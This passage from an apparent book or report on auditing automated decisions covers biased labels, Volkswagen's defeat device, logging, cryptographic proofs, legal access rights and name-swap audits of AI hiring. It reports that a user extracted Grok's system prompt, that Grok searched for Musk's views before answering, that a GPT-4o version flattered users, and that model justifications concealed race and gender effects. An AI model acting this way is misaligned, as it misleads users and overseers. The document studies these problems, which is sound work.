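Suppose a firm's screener scores men 12 points higher than women on average. Suppose also that the men are 2 points more productive, but the firm chose to predict hours at work, where the gap is 7. An ideal rule using the firm's inputs would give a gap of 9. So 2 points of the gap come from the difference in productivity, 5 from the choice of outcome, 2 from the inputs and 3 from the training.

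The sum always works out because each term cancels part of the next, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find. Nobody has a record of how productive people are, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a cashier's output is difficult to define, since it could be total sales, punctuality, or how often the till balances. A firm and a rejected applicant who disagree about the definition will also disagree about how much of the gap the firm caused. The firm may also be responsible for a difference that existed beforehand, since women can be less productive at a firm because it treats them badly. And the formula measures the effect of a choice, not the reason for it. Predicting hours would add 5 points to the gap whether the managers wanted fewer women or chose hours because they already had the timesheets.

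All this is possible only if the firm has kept the material. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, are retrained so often that their operators may not keep old versions. Companies that sell software to public agencies often want to keep its workings secret. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect, and people may wrongly assume that a decision based on data is objective. In a shorter paper on the same argument, Sunstein and his co-authors (2020) say that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

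### When cost stood in for illness

One of the four, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the best-known study of a badly chosen label, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the help, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

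The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the program's inputs, its objective and the patients' later medical records. Among patients who had just reached the automatic threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score.

The program didn't use race as an input. It was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a program that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that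 some Black patients found it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, that some trusted doctors less, and that some doctors treated them differently.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' known illnesses, which a real program would have to predict, so the researchers also trained three new predictors that differed only in the label and looked at the top 3% of patients each one picked.

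| What the predictor was trained on | Share of all costs among those picked | Share of all active chronic conditions among those picked | Black patients among those picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the predictors differed much less in how well they identified expensive or ill people. This is good evidence that the label caused much of the gap. The researchers could get this evidence only because they had the data and knew the objective. Someone with only the scores could have found the gap but would have had to guess at its cause.

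The maker's reasons for choosing cost are less clear. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the help was partly meant to save money and insurers had good records of costs. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading programs by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar programs. When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the maker then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

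All this suggests that the maker did not set out to exclude Black patients, though its cooperation is weaker evidence than the rest, because a company that expected bad publicity might also have cooperated. But "mistake" may not be the right word either. Predicting cost was sensible if a hospital mainly wanted to save money but a poor substitute if it wanted to help the sickest people, and the label is the same in both cases. Comparing the maker with its competitors, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, wouldn't settle the matter, because the competitors predicted cost too. We would have learned more about the maker's priorities if it had kept the label after finding out what it did.

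### Volkswagen's test detector

Sometimes a design makes sense for only one purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned their pollution controls fully on only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the software recognised a test. Regulators put a car on rollers and have it follow a published pattern of speeds, so anyone can work out how far it should have travelled after each minute. The software at first treated a drive as a test if the temperatures and air pressure were in the usual range when the engine started. It then compared the distance covered with curves drawn around the official tests. Once the car was outside every curve, the software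 switched to its settings for normal driving. An early version had no curves, but later ones had seven and then ten. For three of the ten, the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees.

The documentation called this function the "customer-specific acoustic condition", as if it had to do with engine noise. But software that adjusts noise does not need the distance curves from an American or European emissions test. Someone had to enter those curves, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for it.

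In an earlier case, the makers' aims were less clear. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer mixture of fuel when the air conditioning was on. This prevented stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. Official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. Engineers might have written such a rule to fix the stalling, to get around the test, or both. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

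Finding Volkswagen's software took more than access to the code. The official tests could not expose it, because it reduced the cars' emissions during them. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air regulator, CARB, credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, with first raising questions about the cars' emissions. The regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015, two years before Contag and colleagues published their analysis, Volkswagen admitted what it had hidden.

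Contag and colleagues had to piece the mechanism together from several sources. They downloaded copies of the software from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and got others from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. The enthusiasts also traded confidential documents from Bosch, which made the engine computers. These included diagrams of each function and files that matched variable names to places in the code. The researchers couldn't be certain that the documents were genuine, but they checked that key parts matched the software. They then wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the software for the same mechanism and found a possible defeat device in 406.

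The code made the test detector's purpose clear, but not who was responsible for it. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the detector and Volkswagen had switched it on, and no sign that car makers wrote any of the code themselves. An investigator would need emails and witnesses to learn who asked for the detector, or who at either company knew what it was for.

### Grok's instructions and searches

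A trained model rarely contains anything as plain as Volkswagen's curves. But the developers of a language model usually give it a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's question. These instructions are in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains them can read what the developers asked for.

In February 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok 3, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, one of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The printout alone was weak evidence, because a chatbot can make up instructions, but xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that this one was real. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and changed the prompt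 without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". He added, according to Windows Central, that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

The prompt showed that somebody at xAI had wanted Grok to leave out sources critical of the two men, but not whether that person was trying to please Musk, distrusted the sources, or was following an order. Babuschkin's account is plausible, but it suited the company, and outsiders could not check it without xAI's internal records. Even if it is true, it means one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

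A second episode, in July, was nearly the reverse. Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions although nothing in its prompt seemed to tell it to. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported a similar result on his first attempt in his blog post *Grok*. When he asked which side Grok supported and demanded a one-word answer, its visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel". The Decoder reported that Grok also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

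The prompt that Willison got Grok to print included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and it did not mention Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

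On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then, to "align itself with the company", searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another new instruction, which Willison also published, barred the model from searching the web for its own identity or preferences.

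The visible reasoning listed the search queries and the pages they returned, which is good evidence that the searches took place but weaker evidence that Musk's posts decided the answer. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". This suggests that the search affected the answer, but the model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. To separate the two effects, someone would have to ask the question many times with Musk's posts and many times without them.

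The searches also can't show what xAI wanted. If the printed prompt was complete, Grok had no written instruction to consult Musk. But xAI could have rewarded Grok during training for agreeing with him, or the habit could have developed without anyone wanting it, and a user would have seen the same searches either way. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know which answers xAI had rewarded in training. For the kind of hiring program Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, outsiders could look up one label and one set of past cases. A language model has no single label to look up, because it learns from vast amounts of text and then from many further rounds of training.

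### What the design leaves out

Even complete access to a system may not show why anyone uses it. Two hospitals could buy the same program, one to find its sickest patients and the other to cut its spending on emergencies. The code, label and training data would be the same for both, so nobody could tell the hospitals' aims apart by studying the program. Likewise, the 100-point limit in the loan example doesn't show the bank's aim, since a cautious lender might have set the same limit.

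The law does not always require proof of what a system's makers intended. Kleinberg and colleagues say a firm discriminates unlawfully if its software for hiring salespeople ranks white applicants higher because customers buy more from white salespeople, even if its managers care only about sales. American law also restricts practices that disadvantage one group more than others without a good business reason, whatever the employer intended. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a proposed way to measure unjustified differences in the treatment of similarly qualified people, regardless of intent. This could help rejected applicants without anyone discovering a motive, but it would be less useful to a court or newspaper trying to establish whether officials had lied about their reasons.

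Officials may also find software useful for deflecting blame. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, a 2025 article, cites research in which people felt less anger about sexist hiring decisions when an algorithm, rather than a human recruiter, had made them. A manager who expects a decision to be unpopular therefore has a reason to let a program make it. If an outside company supplied the program and keeps its workings secret, the manager can truthfully say he doesn't know how it reached the decision.

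When people and software share a decision, it can be harder to tell who is responsible for it. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide who received the extra help, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a little of the program's bias. If a very sick patient had missed out, her doctor could have pointed to her low score, and the program's maker could have replied that the score was only meant to inform the doctor.

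Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper regulation, investigators could see every case in which a person overrode the software. That would help test an official's claim that the computer made the decision. But a manager might choose a program because he expects it to reject the people he wants to exclude, and he would then never need to override it.

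## Records and access needed to reconstruct a decision

An investigator with enough records can rerun a program's past decision. A post on the LSE's blog argues that a program's decisions can therefore be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats. How easy the review is depends on what the company kept and whom it gives access.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose the bank in the loan example has added a language model to its system. The model reads the woman's form and payslips, fetches her file from a credit bureau, checks the bank's lending manual and sends her details to the scoring program, which returns 118. The model then drafts a refusal, which a loan officer can accept or change. To be able to repeat this process, the bank would have to keep everything in the left-hand column.

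| Item in the log | What nobody can find out without it |
|---|---|
| The form and payslips exactly as she sent them | Whether the model misread her income |
| The versions of the scoring rule and the language model | Whether her postcode carried 30 points that day, or engineers changed the figure later |
| The prompt | Whether the bank had told the model to be wary of applicants like her |
| The settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words | Whether a rerun took place under the same conditions |
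| The random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices | Whether another draw would have produced a different recommendation |
| Copies of the documents the model retrieved | Whether her credit file contained a mistake at the time |
| The model's requests to other programs, and their replies | Whether the scoring program received the figures on her form |
| The threshold | Whether a score of 118 would have been good enough a week earlier |
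| Any change made by the loan officer | Whether a person or the software refused her |

The bank could recover some missing items from elsewhere, since somebody probably wrote a memo about the 100-point limit. The credit file is harder to recover because the bureau keeps updating it, so a link to the file will later lead to a different version. If the file contained another person's default when the bank consulted it, and the bureau has since deleted the entry, a rerun might approve the loan, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the officer had overridden the software.

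*Traceability* is the degree to which people can use records to link a past decision to its inputs, the model version, the data behind it and the people responsible. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll also calls for records of how people created the system and for what purpose, so that an investigator can explain why it behaves as it does. For the bank, these would include the minutes of the meeting where it set the limit, the tests its engineers ran, and the name of whoever approved the result.

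Some technical standards are similarly ambitious. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites one that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". But the paper points out that nothing in the record can show whether that reason has been established. The bank's records might link the 100-point limit to a request headed "reduce defaults", but that stated purpose could be a pretext.

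### Decisions that people could not check

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. Now an assessor asked a long list of questions, and a program sorted each person into a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

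Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and its lawyers learned how the program worked. A software company had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Some of the answers were also misleading, as when an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Anyone who knew the amputee could have spotted that error in a log of the answers. To find the diabetes error, someone had to compare the installed program with the one the state had meant to use. The courts blocked the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

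In Houston, the school district judged teachers partly by scores from a program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company that produced the scores, SAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal it even to the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores. The district also told teachers that if it corrected one teacher's information, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

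In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm denies people a fair process, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it in this way. He did not think SAS had to disclose its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

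The Legal Aid Agency, which pays defence lawyers in England and Wales, used a calculator to work out the fee it offered barristers in a large fraud case, and refused to show them how the calculator worked. In R (Ames) v Lord Chancellor (2018), the High Court found this lack of transparency unlawful. Although a fee calculator is far easier to understand than a neural network, the barristers could not check their offer, just as the Houston teachers could not check their scores.

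Arkansas was the only case in which people learned the real causes of a decision, and it took a lawsuit. The causes were largely mistakes that nobody had intended or could have admitted to. Rerunning the decision with the right version of the program would have exposed them without anyone having to ask officials what they were thinking.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Even if SAS had published its program, the teachers would still have had to trust that the district's scores came from that version. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing source code is neither enough to hold decision-makers to account nor always necessary, and that it can do harm, for instance by helping tax cheats avoid an audit. They propose that an agency instead prove *procedural regularity*, meaning roughly that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same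 rule to everyone.

The proof starts with a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Let R be the bank's scoring rule, including the 100-point limit, and let k be a long random number that the bank keeps secret. Before it accepts any applications, the bank publishes

c = H(R, k),

where H is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Outsiders cannot work out R from c. Nor can the bank later find a different rule that gives the same c, so it cannot change the contents of the envelope.

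When the woman applies with details x and receives the decision d, the bank sends her a *zero-knowledge proof* of this statement:

there are an R and a k such that H(R, k) = c and R(x) = d.

She can check the proof on her own computer. It convinces her that the rule in the envelope produced her refusal but reveals nothing else about the rule.

A simple game shows how someone can prove something about a secret without giving the secret away. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers the man can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball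 is red.

The bank could still cheat by writing a new commitment after seeing the applications and backdating it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a blockchain-based public record that prevents this. It is designed for cases where the government keeps even the law secret, such as rules about when officials may read encrypted data. Decisions that involve chance need another safeguard. In a visa lottery, an official could try thousands of random seeds until a friend won, so the seed has to come from a source the official does not control. In a talk abstract, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, Kroll adds that the resulting logs give the public immediate assurance while preserving evidence for later investigations.

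These methods would have helped with some of the real cases. If Arkansas had committed to the correct program, the software company could not have produced valid proofs with the version that mishandled diabetes. But if the state had committed to the faulty version, every proof would still have been valid. A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true. If the woman's file contains a stranger's default, the bank can prove that it processed the default as its rule requires.

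The bank can prove more about its rule if it chooses, for example that the rule has no entry for race, or that the postcode contributed 30 of her points. Even with no entry for race, the postcode could act as a proxy for it. Neither proof would show why the managers chose the rule. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, developed a computer check for whether a protocol identifies everyone who misbehaves, and tried it on Kroll's protocol. They define misbehaviour as a deviation from the protocol that causes a security violation. By that definition, managers who set a limit of 100 points to drive away small borrowers have not misbehaved if they sealed the limit in the envelope first and then stuck to it.

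Computing such a proof takes far more work than computing the decision, though this hardly matters for a short scoring rule. Proofs for large neural networks were long infeasible, but in 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could generate one for a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a loan decision, but probably not for a chatbot that answers millions of people.

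### Why language models are harder to replay

The scoring program will return 118 every time the bank reruns it on the same form, but the language model in front of it may give different answers to the same input, even with random word selection turned off.

A language model can produce different text from the same request because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts the hundred billion billion, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model adds many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling at the time. The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change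 which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then builds on that word.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. On their test server, the improved version of this fix took about 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

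Those differences were harmless, but others have affected whether the answer was right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller reasoning model with the randomness off and changed only the hardware and the number of requests processed together. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A bank could therefore record the prompt, settings and seed correctly and still get a different recommendation when it replayed the case on newer machines.

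The name of a model may not be enough to identify the system that produced an answer. OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days, but users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. The company later reported that the fault affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. A customer's log from that hour would have contained the right model name and no sign of the fault. Companies also retire old models, and a customer who never had a copy cannot rerun them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of the models it had released publicly, but this would help an outside investigator only if the company let her use them.

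Decisions are even harder to reproduce when several models pass work to one another. If each of 20 steps had a 98% chance of coming out the same, all 20 would do so only about two times in three. Some steps may also search the web or query a database whose contents have changed. The bank can largely avoid this problem by recording the result of every step at the time, including any chain of thought, though a chain of thought may not give the model's real reasons. An investigator can then rerun a single step a hundred times with its recorded inputs. If the model recommends refusal 55 times and approval 45 times, chance was part of the reason the woman didn't get her loan.

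### Tracing an answer to its training data

A log of one decision doesn't explain why the model learned to respond as it did, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues wanted companies to store their training data. With a scoring rule, engineers can remove some of the old loans, retrain the rule and see whether the postcode still gets 30 points. Retraining a large language model for each question would be too expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts.

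One way to trace an answer back to training data is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, released in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an answer from one of the institute's open models that appear word for word in the trillions of words the model learned from. This works only where developers make the training data available, which most leading companies don't do. A match also shows only that the model could have picked up the phrase from that document, since it might have written the same words without it.

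*Influence functions* aim at the cause. They estimate how some measure of the model's output, m, would change if one training example, z, had counted slightly more during training. The estimate for each unit of extra weight is

−∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its error on the example. The two gradients, marked ∇, show how the output and the error respond to small changes in the weights. H is here a table of how the total training error curves as pairs of weights change. With billions of weights, the table would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it, and the formula itself assumes a small change near the end point of training.

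In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues applied a related method to a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that had influenced the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact in it. The two sets of passages often differed, though less so for larger models. Someone asking where a model got an idea may therefore want to know which documents state it or which ones influenced the answer. If the bank's model is biased against tenants because thousands of documents describe them as unreliable, no single document is responsible.

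### Who may see the records

The woman cannot do any of this herself unless the law gives her access. In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The main ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

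A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Either that score was not the one used to decide her case, or something important was missing. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which people were given the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

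The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which is close to a requirement of faithfulness. The credit company in the case would also have to explain why its two results differed. But the Court said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because people need a concise explanation they can understand. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how much different personal data would have changed the result. That would be more useful to her than a formula, but harder to verify.

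Officials may instead verify the explanation. When a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever trade secrets were at stake. Review by officials is a middle course between full publication and the Houston judge's solution, which protects the trade secret but stops the agency from using the scores. It depends on a judge or regulator having the time and skill to examine a scoring system.

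The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep records, but the main ones do not yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed both duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 12 does not list prompts, random seeds or retrieved documents among the things credit systems must log, so a bank might comply and still be unable to reproduce a decision to refuse credit.

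Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the article covers decisions in which a person takes part, whereas the GDPR's rules concern fully automated ones. The postponement did not include Article 86, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date, which is 2 August 2026 according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, however, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. The exemption for older systems also limits this right, because it covers the whole Act and not just the logging duties. A person refused a loan in late 2026 would be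 better off relying on the GDPR.

American borrowers have an older and narrower right. Under the rule on credit refusals, a lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. For 25 months, it must also keep the application and the recorded information it used to evaluate it. But the rule gives the applicant no right to see the scoring program or run it again. If the lender's letter lists her card balances as the reason but her postcode mattered more, she is unlikely to find out unless a regulator investigates or she sues.

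### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The developers of the most advanced language models have begun letting a few outsiders see far more than any of these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests such models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help criminals or competitors, so independent evaluators will examine it and publish their conclusions. This reasoning resembles the EU Court's treatment of trade secrets.

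According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

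A dispute has already tested this arrangement. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of an October report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic declined, saying the missing passages could help other developers. In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne accepted that this might justify withholding the passages from the public. But he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity was no reason to keep them from a committee responsible for scrutiny. A court applying the EU ruling could at least have seen the material before deciding.

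OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. The company chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, with a team of six, on whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them. One of the project's questions is whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning if the models did this.

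In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the scheme fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits of its work publicly, and soon used it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that it might not reach a definite finding as a result. If Apollo had not been free to say so, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

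Neither company has an agreed minimum to meet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. These evaluators study how models tend to behave and how companies manage the risks, and a bank's customer cannot ask them to investigate why it refused her a loan. But they can talk to the employees who trained the model and compare what they say with the company's records, which she and the court in Vienna cannot easily do.

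## Changing the inputs to see what moves the decision

If the bank let the woman resubmit her loan application with only the postcode changed, she could find out whether her postcode had led the bank to reject her, without seeing the scoring rule or trusting anyone at the bank. This would be a counterfactual test, which investigators can repeat on software thousands of times.

### A test on 1,000 loan files

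Suppose a regulator suspects that the bank's software responds to applicants' names. She takes 1,000 old applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one carries name A, common in one ethnic group, and the other carries name B, common in another. Let M(x) be 1 if the software approves file x and 0 if it refuses. The gap in approval rates across n files is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [M(xᵢ with name A) − M(xᵢ with name B)].

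A file that gets the same decision under both names adds nothing to the sum. So if the software approves b files only under name A and c files only under name B,

Δ = (b − c)/n.

The regulator finds that b is 90 and c is 42, so the gap is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8 percentage points. Another batch of files would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies from batch to batch, is

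√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(132 − 2.3) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. The gap is more than four times as large, and its true value probably lies between about 2.6 and 7 points. Researchers often use *McNemar's test* instead, which compares the split with coin tosses. A set of 132 tosses would divide as unevenly as 90 to 42 less than once in 10,000 tries.

The regulator can conclude that the name affects some of the software's decisions, because nothing else differed between the copies. She couldn't have learned this by comparing real applicants from the two groups, who differ in income, debts and much else. But the test does not show why the name matters, or whether anyone at the bank wanted it to.

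If the software always gives the same answer to the same file, the test shows that the name decided the outcome for 132 applicants and made no difference to the other 868. The average gap between the names can hide this. If half of the 132 had done better with one name and half with the other, the gap would have been zero, although the name would have decided just as many cases.

If the software includes a language model whose answers vary, some of the 132 differences are due to chance, and the regulator has to run each file many times. Suppose one applicant gets her loan in 50 of 100 runs under her own name, B, and in 70 of 100 under name A. Her name lowered her chances by 20 percentage points. But the software might also have refused her under name A, so nobody can say whether her name caused the refusal she received.

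Researchers can also easily change more than one thing by accident. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. The researchers then noticed that they had put the two sets of names on different applications. When they corrected this, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### Language models as recruiters

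Researchers have repeated the field experiments on human employers using language models as the recruiters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to how its successor will decide.

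Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs. The white name must have done better in about 1,460 of them, so a name that helped on average may still have hurt many candidates.

The rest of the prompt can affect a decision as much as the choice of model. Earlier researchers had found that, in simple hiring tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this, then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Even with the instructions against bias still in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour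 of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Adding details about Meta, for example, raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also asked them to pick the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it made little difference.

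The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read them. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's visible reasoning when they looked closely at 63 résumés for which its decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. A manager who read only the justifications would have had no reason to suspect that race or gender affected the decisions.

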